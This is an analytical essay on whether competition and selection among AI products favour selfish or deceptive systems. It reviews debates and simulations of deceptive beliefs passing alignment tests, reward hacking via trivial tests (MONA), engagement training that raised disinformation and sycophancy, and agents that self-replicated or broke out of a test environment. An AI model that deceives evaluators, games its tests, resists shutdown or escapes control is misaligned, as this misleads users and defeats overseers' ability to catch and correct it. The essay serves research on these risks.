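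Whether breaking the law is profitable depends on how often inspectors catch violations. If a violation earns €10,000 and carries a €150,000 fine, it is profitable when inspectors catch one violation in twenty, because the expected fine is €7,500. It loses money when they catch one in ten. Competition therefore favours this kind of selfishness only where detection is poor, much as customers reward errors only when they can't see them.

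Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety, citing the move from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction,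 and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

In the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI development is far from those cases because developers borrow from many rivals, make large changes at once and have some idea of what each change will do.

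They think market competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. However, a chatbot's wrong answer, unlike a plane crash, may never come to light, so the comparison with aviation is most convincing for visible harms.

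Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The traits that selection favours depend heavily on who is buying. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* suggests that consumers reward usefulness and sycophancy, while military buyers value extreme obedience, even though some orders are bad.

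Boudry and Friederich say domestication would end if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power or money, they could evolve much as Hendrycks fears. An accident or a malicious developer could start this. Even then the selection might not be blind, because capable systems could plan their own successors.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people select and hides its selfishness from them. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection creates selfishness, but training could have produced the selfishness instead. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out such scenarios.

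### The 2026 exchange

In the journal *PNAS* in 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think breeding can go wrong too. A diagram in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates one reason. People bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over them, but they will probably select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control.

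In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can write software and spend money.

He also responds to the objection that AI has many selectors. A company may select for docility, while platforms using its model may select for engagement or for getting past content filters. Boudry points out that crops had many selectors too, since thousands of independent farmers bred them, and he thinks varied buyers make it less likely that one type of AI will win everywhere. He compares AI systems selected for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He attributes the harm to people pursuing profit and sees no need to call the product selfish. This is mostly a disagreement about how to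 describe the process, because Boudry accepts that selection for engagement may do social harm.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million independent trials with no failures.

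Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin making a similar point: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." But breeders' ignorance also caused problems. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on.

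The disagreement that matters most for market selection is about deception. Boudry argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone, since its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He quotes Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. This may fairly describe work inside a company, but customers choose between whole products. An assistant that convincingly exaggerates how much work it has done could keep more customers than an honest one. Boudry has also argued that deceptive behaviour is at a disadvantage because developers retrain models that seem to deceive people, but this can only be true of deception that someone discovers.

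The two sides also disagree about how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability. A commenter on Boudry's essay points to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of control, but evolution would also require altered copies that compete with one another.

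Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable criteria in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. Without such criteria, regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem.

The eighth prediction depends on who is right in this dispute. If Boudry and Friederich are right, a trait such as resisting shutdown will become rarer in successive commercial versions once developers can detect it, but if Hendrycks is right, it will become more common where competition is fiercest.

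### Evolution and breeding as analogies for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare gradient descent itself with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, training an AI toward one goal may produce an AI that pursues others.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, contrasts natural selection with gradient descent. Natural selection works on a genome, about 750 megabytes of DNA in humans, which has to guide the building of an entire brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of an AI directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference matters for honesty and friendship. They argue that early humans benefited from looking like good friends, but a few genes could not encode a complete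 guide to lying, so genes that made people into real friends were a simpler solution.

Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find simple solutions. A model might therefore learn to be honest wherever raters check without becoming honest in general. This would produce the gap between tested and untested conduct described in the sixth prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions too. Emergent misalignment also suggests that models can pick up broad traits from narrow training. We need experiments to find out how far honesty generalises, because we can't infer it from the analogy.

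Selective breeding resembles training more closely than evolution does in one respect, because developers choose the examples and the score, much as a breeder chooses which animals mate and how they live. No one made such choices in evolution. The comparison with breeding is also more encouraging, since breeders have produced many friendly dogs. But a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent calculates how to change each parameter.

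Market selection has a closer counterpart to the narrow genome than gradient descent does. A company that replaces one training recipe with another chooses between fairly short sets of instructions, each of which produces billions of parameters. This resembles selection between genomes and fits Byrnes's view that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection can try entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed design. Market selection can also choose between different designs.

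The table sets out which features of the two analogies apply to each process.

| Feature of the analogy | Training | Version testing | Customer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection: each round provides few bits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection: whole designs compete | No, the design stays fixed during a run | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection: nobody sets an overall goal | No | No | Yes, though each buyer has goals |
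| Breeding: one party decides what to reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breeding: one party controls the environment | Yes | Only partly, since users bring their own requests | No |
| Breeding: useful variants must exist first | Only among sampled answers, and not when staff write examples | Yes, though staff design the variants | Yes |

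## Simulations of selection among AI systems

In a real market, products change for many reasons at once, so the effect of selection is hard to see. Simulations can isolate it. In one, selection changed how AI agents behaved although nobody trained the model they ran on. A second, much more abstract simulation treats safety tests as a form of selection and is used to study which harmful traits can pass them. A third added selection to gradient descent, and the combination found strategies that gradient descent alone almost never did.

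### A market without training

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 20 AI agents that solve arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer.

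Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start would bankrupt it. In the token condition, there was no penalty for errors, but each output token cost one unit, so an agent lost money whenever it used more than 100 tokens on an answer.

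Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the simulation picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's system prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction didn't mention accuracy, costs or the market. The agents didn't know the payment rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't work out a strategy.

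In a third, neutral condition there were no payments. Each round, the simulation removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final agents descended from the most successful founder |
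|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (errors cost money) | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Token (output costs money) | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| Neutral (no payments) | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

Anyone can read the evolved prompts to see what changed. In the accuracy condition, late prompts told the agent to work step by step and double-check its calculations. In the token condition, one prompt told the agent it was "a silent calculator", and others banned any reasoning or explanation.

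Selection did this with very little information. A run in the accuracy condition replaced only about 19 agents. Each replacement involved choosing which of 20 agents to remove (at most 4.3 bits) and drawing a parent from the top quarter or so (about 2 bits). The total was somewhat over 100 bits per run. This was enough because Claude could already do long multiplication if it wrote out the steps, so the prompt only had to make it write them out.

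### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token condition because it was a correlated trait, linked in this model to the number of tokens an agent used. The condition didn't reward wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues had turned off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, so an agent had to do its working in the answer itself. When prompts saved money by leaving out the working, most of the correct answers were lost.

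Across all 1,751 agents, token use had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy and accounted for about two thirds of its variance. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it is a property of the model rather than a result of selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models reason better when they write out their steps. A company that charged by the token could have predicted this collapse. A collapse that depended on a link nobody had noticed would be harder to predict. Emergent misalignment, the link researchers found between insecure code and broader misbehaviour, is an example of such a link.

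The collapse also required a market that paid in full for wrong answers. Suppose a market charged agents for tokens, also fined them for errors, and contained only the two types that evolved, a careful one (94% accuracy, 443 tokens) and a terse one (10% accuracy, 160 tokens). The careful agent would spend 283 more units per answer and make 0.84 fewer errors, so it would earn more whenever the fine was above about 337 units. If buyers imposed a fine of 500 units for every error they noticed, they would have to notice at least 67% of errors for the careful agent to earn more.

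This supports the prediction that accuracy won't help a product where people can't check its answers. But the simulation has no customers who might compare products or complain, and real companies would probably notice if 90% of their answers were wrong. A gradual decline in accuracy from 94% to 90% in work that few people check seems a more realistic danger.

### What the neutral condition rules out

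Some of the changes could have come from the rewriting rather than from selection. For example, Claude may tend to add advice about care and rigour whenever it rewrites a prompt. The neutral condition includes rewriting but not selection, so it roughly isolates the transmission term in the Price equation.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points. This rise was statistically significant before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.039), but not after (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, a rise this large is still a reason to suspect that the rewriting is biased. It is also about half the 57-point rise in the accuracy condition, so it would be wrong to credit all of that rise to selection.

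The difference between conditions in the last round is better evidence. Accuracy was 94% with fines and 67% without any payments, a gap that remains significant after correction (p = 0.041). This gap may understate the effect of selection, because rewriting had less opportunity to change the prompts in the accuracy condition, which replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, than in the neutral condition, which replaced two. In the token condition, selection had to overcome any bias toward longer answers, and final accuracy was 57 points lower than in the neutral condition. However, rewriting alone could have caused the rise in token use under the accuracy condition.

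Real markets have no neutral condition. If all chatbots become wordier over several years, customers may have favoured wordy ones, or developers may have tended to build them that way.

### What a fixed model leaves out

In this simulation, selection could only choose among behaviours that Claude Sonnet 4.6 already shows under some prompt. It couldn't produce an agent that multiplied accurately in 100 tokens unless some prompt already made the model do so. Gradient descent might produce one by rewarding answers that are both short and correct, which would weaken the correlation that caused the collapse. Training can therefore sometimes separate two traits that selection among prompts has to take together.

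Selection also removed much of the initial variety. In eight of the ten token-condition runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Any further change then depended on new rewrites of closely related prompts.

Real products inherit more than prompts. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied selection to model weights. They merged the weights of different parent models, made small random changes and kept the offspring that performed best, without using gradients. Accuracy rose by up to 54.8% over the best model in the initial population. Real developers can also train models on whatever the market rewards, as Batu El and James Zou did with the approval of simulated audiences.

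Selection among prompts can work well when the market rewards the right behavior. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents running on the same frozen model bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, so an agent profits by leaving the problem in a state that others will pay to continue from. Rewards for success come from outside the market. Bankrupt agents disappear, and wealthy ones produce altered copies.

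In the best run with a small Llama model, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone with no limit on answer length. The average across runs was 43.9%, so the market reliably improved on its weak starting agents but did not reliably beat the single model.

Competition can also change agents without any selection between them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), agents bid for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that couldn't check them. Each agent then read the record of a session and rewrote its own instructions. When agents had permission to deceive, one model, Qwen3-Max, went from winning 12% of contracts to winning 56%, and it made false claims more often.

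The simulation never removed or copied an agent, so the agents changed through individual learning. Before any rewriting, all six models already made false claims in at least 84% of single-turn sessions, even when their instructions didn't mention deception, so competition didn't create the dishonesty from nothing. The agents mainly learned how to use it to win.

### Tests that deceptive models can pass

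The token condition ignored accuracy completely, but most buyers and testers catch some faults and miss others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this intermediate case. A population of simulated models takes an alignment test, which checks whether they behave as their makers want, and those with higher scores leave more descendants.

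Each simulated AI system is a list of what Eicher calls beliefs, not a language model. Each belief is a pair of numbers, a signal that measures how good the belief looks on the test and a value that measures how good its effects on the world are. A belief with a positive signal and a negative value is deceptive.

Each question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score on the question is

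score = sum over beliefs of (belief's activation / total activation) × belief's signal

A model's fitness is its average score over all questions that activate at least one belief. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(β × fitness), where β sets the strength of selection. With β = 5, a model with a fitness of 0.7 is about 12 times as likely to be chosen as one with a fitness of 0.2.

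Suppose a question equally activates two beliefs, with signals of 0.9 and 0.3. The score is 0.6 whether the first belief has a value of 0.8 or −0.8, because the formula doesn't contain the values. Selection can therefore improve value only if value is correlated with signal.

In the simplest version, Eicher draws beliefs from a normal distribution in which this correlation is ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

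deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. After selection, the share was 35% when ρ was 0, because selection had removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, whether or not they were harmful. It was zero when ρ was 1. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the result, with between 19% and 21% of the final beliefs deceptive at every strength Eicher tried.

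A later version draws beliefs from three clusters. Beneficial and deceptive beliefs both have an average signal of 0.7, while neutral ones average 0.2. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. The two percentages measure different things, because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its value is negative and its signal positive. The deceptive share was therefore probably above 10% from the start. An increase still makes sense, since selection against neutral beliefs raises the share of the other two clusters.

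Eicher also allowed mutation, which randomly replaces some of a model's beliefs with new ones. Under strong selection, the extra variation raised the population's average fitness on the test from 0.70 to 0.96. It did not make the population any more beneficial, and the average true value was still slightly negative, at −0.08.

When evaluators gradually became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the average value. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised the average value and left fitness about the same. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

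Much of this follows from the assumptions. The deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation look as good as beneficial ones because their signals are set that way, and only experiments can settle whether deception by real AI systems is as hard to detect. The simulation also adds the beliefs together, whereas real faults interact. Still, if the test stands for customers' judgment, the simulation suggests that how well customers can judge a product matters more than how quickly they abandon a bad one.

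### An outer loop over gradient descent

Eicher's population and Pilgrim's market leave out gradient descent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) combines it with selection through population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Gradient descent updates each learner in an inner loop. After a set number of steps, an outer loop copies the parameters and settings of the best 20% of learners over those of the worst 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the step size. Training then continues.

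Krueger and colleagues were concerned about systems that improve their score by changing the problems they will face. For example, a news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate by understanding its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Developers normally want only the first. An ordinary training method may never find the second, because it doesn't account for the effect of current recommendations on future readers.

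To check whether a training method finds such options, they built a very simple test. The learner has only two parameters, which are its guesses for two random numbers. Each step works as follows:

1. The environment draws two numbers, both of which are zero on average.
2. The loss is the squared error of the two guesses.
3. Gradient descent moves each guess a little toward the number just drawn.
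4. If the second guess was above 0.5, the first number in the next step will be exactly 0.

The intended solution is to guess 0 for both numbers. If each number normally has a variance of 1, the average total loss is 2. But if a learner keeps its second guess just above 0.5, it can predict the first number perfectly, so its loss on that number falls from 1 to 0. Its loss on the second number rises from 1 to about 1.25. The total is then about 1.25, so the learner does better overall by guessing the second number badly.

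Gradient descent doesn't find this option. The gradient for the second guess is 2 × (guess − number), which averages 2 × guess, so any guess above zero tends to move back toward zero. The benefit appears in the next step's loss, and the gradient has no term for it. In the experiments, learners without an outer loop almost never used the option.

With population-based training, some learners did make their own problem easier. The random numbers shift the guesses, so in a large population a few learners will have a second guess above 0.5 by chance. This makes their problem easier and lowers their loss, so the outer loop copies their parameters over those of worse learners. Gradient descent pulls the guesses back toward zero until the next round of copying.

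Selection and retraining work against each other here, as they do in the simple model of compliments. As Krueger and colleagues expected, learners used the option more often when copying was more frequent and the population was larger. The loss function was the same with and without the outer loop.

### Playing against a past self

In a second test, each learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but costs a full point in the next one, so a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should defect. The learners did defect without an outer loop, but many cooperated when trained with population-based training and large populations.

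This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, and so measured performance over a period no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and is already benefiting from it. The outer loop can therefore reward cooperation without measuring its future effects.

Something similar could happen when people compare rival chatbots. A chatbot may look better on any given day because its users have spent a year learning to ask questions it can answer. A/B tests are less affected because they assign users at random, but users may already have adapted to the old version.

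Such behaviour can also arise without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action, without a population. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only under specially chosen starting conditions. Training for immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore later rewards, even without selection.

### A simulated news service

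Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When the service put an article at the top of the page, readers became more interested in that type. Readers who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The simulation ran 20 of these learners, each with its own copy of the audience, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate.

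Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, and it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Because accurate recommenders might change their audiences more anyway, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners with an outer loop caused more change than those without one above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy, so only fairly good learners seem able to exploit the effect.

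The simulation shows that selecting for accurate predictions can increase the influence of recommendations on readers. It assumes that this influence exists, so it isn't evidence that recommendations influence readers. The pattern depended on the settings, and held when the audience started out evenly mixed and its composition changed faster than individual readers' interests.

A company that repeatedly keeps the version with the best retention runs a similar outer loop, but much more slowly and with far fewer candidates. Krueger and colleagues found that small populations and long gaps between rounds of copying weaken the effect. This suggests that a company comparing four versions every few months is unlikely to stumble on a subtle way of changing its users. The risk would be greater if the company ran hundreds of automated tests a week.

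They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes a sacrifice now to get an easier problem later, another learner benefits. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well in a setup with only ten learners and copying at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

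In the news service, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the audience. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the audiences grow apart, and a recommender that fits one may not fit the next. A company could try something similar by frequently reassigning users to versions at random. This would make it harder for a version to benefit from changing its users, but it would also make slow harms such as dependence harder to trace to the version that caused them.

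### Later work on language models

Krueger and colleagues used tiny learners, and their strongest results came from problems built to reveal the effect. Later work covers parts of the mechanism in language models, but no one seems to have directly tested whether an outer loop teaches a language model to shape its future users.

The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining on human text does not account for the consequences of a model's output, because the output cannot affect text that people have already written. This is only partly true when the training data includes text that models wrote or influenced, such as logged conversations with a chatbot.

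Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, show that population-based training works on language models. They used reinforcement learning to train eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. During training, better copies replaced those that lagged far behind on a separate set of puzzles. With well-chosen settings, average accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs. With poor settings, the figures were 76.4% and 40.9%, because the independent runs deteriorated and never recovered.

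Xu and colleagues also trained a population on a broader mix of tasks, including mathematics and programming. They then combined the population's final settings into one set and used it to train eight independent copies of the starting model on the same tasks. These copies did better than models with the original settings, but not as well as the population. Copying trained parameters therefore seems to add something beyond finding good settings. This matters for Krueger and colleagues' concern because copying parameters lets an outer loop spread a behaviour directly. But an answer to one puzzle doesn't affect which puzzle comes next, so these experiments couldn't test whether the models would learn to change their future tasks.

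*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question, though without an outer loop. The researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming tasks. The model earned one reward for writing correct tests for a program, then another for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the second reward toward the first step, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

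When training credited each step with only its own reward, the model didn't learn to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. This shows, in a language model, that the time span over which training counts reward affects which strategies the model learns. It also suggests how selection could undo the benefit of short-sighted training, since a developer who chose between the two finished models on measured reward would pick the one that wrote trivial tests.

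## Experiments that train models on users' approval

Developers can record how users react to individual answers and train on those reactions, instead of waiting for users to choose between versions. When Meta did this with heart reactions, one training run raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but the model became less helpful by Meta's own measure and said goodbye too often. Experiments with simulated users produced worse side effects, including a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour only in the most suggestible users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its models on live users' reactions several times a day.

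### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. Each step of the training run that Han and colleagues describe used 512 answers, so even if real users had seen them all, the run would have collected about one heart every two steps. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict hearts and used its predictions as the reward.

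The researchers built the model from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it on one million examples. Each example consists of an answer, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and whether the user left a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%.

A heart applies to one answer, whereas a rater compares two, and the user may have left the heart because of an earlier answer or a good mood. To measure how much accuracy is lost without comparisons, Han and colleagues removed one answer from each pair in a public set of paired comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the answer people preferred.

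The heart predictor passed two further tests. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. These scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests.

The correlation is high enough that a company could use the reward model to screen new versions before any live test, which would also speed up version testing. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, and a score that is accurate for ordinary versions can become less accurate once gradient descent starts to exploit its mistakes.

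### What the reward changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger, 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Live heart rate, compared with no weight | Predicted heart score | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
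|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Per million answers, these rates amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the first increase and 19% to 37% for the second. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

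The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, more than the live rates did. Training may have exploited errors in the reward model, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a fall of 0.25 points means raters would be expected to prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. With the smaller weight, the figure is about 52%. Han and colleagues describe the 0.25-point fall as a 16% loss, but percentages of this score mean little because it has no natural zero.

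Safety violations rose by about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points in both versions. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave lower scores even to justified ones. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, with little success. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem, but it only partly did so.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This supports the prediction that training on ratings can change a chatbot's tone within a single run.

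The goodbyes came from a correlation in the data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training then made goodbyes more common, whether or not the user was leaving. In one conversation, the version with the largest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

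But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of heart reactions by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

A repeated "bye" is also unusually easy to notice. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, mainly a sentiment classifier and reading samples, could miss subtler changes. They found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so there is little reason to expect that training on it would make a chatbot more accurate.

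A company that released the version with the most hearts would have chosen the one with the worst goodbye habit. The researchers thought the smaller weight struck a better balance, but someone had to make that judgement, because the larger weight produced more hearts.

### Why training uses a quick proxy

Hearts matter to a company mainly if they indicate that users will come back. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of returning are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning.

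A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 1.08 times the odds of returning. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up ratings and 0.93 for thumbs-down ratings. If 40% of users normally return, these odds ratios correspond to return rates of about 41.9%, 41.2% and 38.3%.

The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it doesn't show that hearts bring people back. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and return. If so, getting more hearts from everyone else might not increase retention.

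The link is also weak for changes of the size that training produced. If the heart ratio is the share of answers with a heart, the largest weight raised it by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise a retention rate of 40% by about 0.005 points, and a live test would need roughly 1.4 billion users per arm to detect the effect. The cheerful tone or the goodbyes could have had much larger effects on retention, in either direction, but the published comparison of the three versions doesn't include retention.

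Training directly on retention would avoid this uncertain link, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Users give a heart to a specific answer within moments of receiving it, but their return in the second week gives very little indication of which answer to reinforce.

Other developers have also used quick signals, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a more cautious approach in Meta's work on engaging chatbots. Meta's researchers tried many user signals but kept only predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select training examples, and considered how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

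### Training to win customers

Products also have to beat their rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each item, the model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked a favourite. The simpler of two training methods fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's written comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

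After training, the researchers had each model compete against its untrained original and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Problem measured | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
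| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The share of election statements containing populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for the Qwen model and from 23.0% to 25.0% for the Llama model.

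The abstract makes these changes sound larger. It pairs a 7.5% gain in engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation (from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts). For elections, it combines the Llama model's gain in votes with the Qwen model's increases in disinformation and populism.

Some of the increases are also hard to distinguish from noise. The Llama model's misrepresentation in sales rose by about three pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, it flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them. The increase in the Qwen model's disinformation on social media is much clearer, from about 17 false posts before training to 49 after.

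False claims can't have been the main reason the models won. In the Llama sales task, the model won 55.9% of its contests, but the additional misrepresentation affected only about 0.3% of pitches. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing that were correlated with the false claims. Perhaps the audience liked specific, confident descriptions, and a model that writes more of these will sometimes invent the specifics.

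El and Zou checked whether the sales training also worked on real people. Given a pitch from the trained Llama model and one from the original, people chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result, but it measures how persuasive the pitches were, not how buyers would react when the watch case arrived and turned out not to be silicone. The simulated customers never received the product, and the researchers acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

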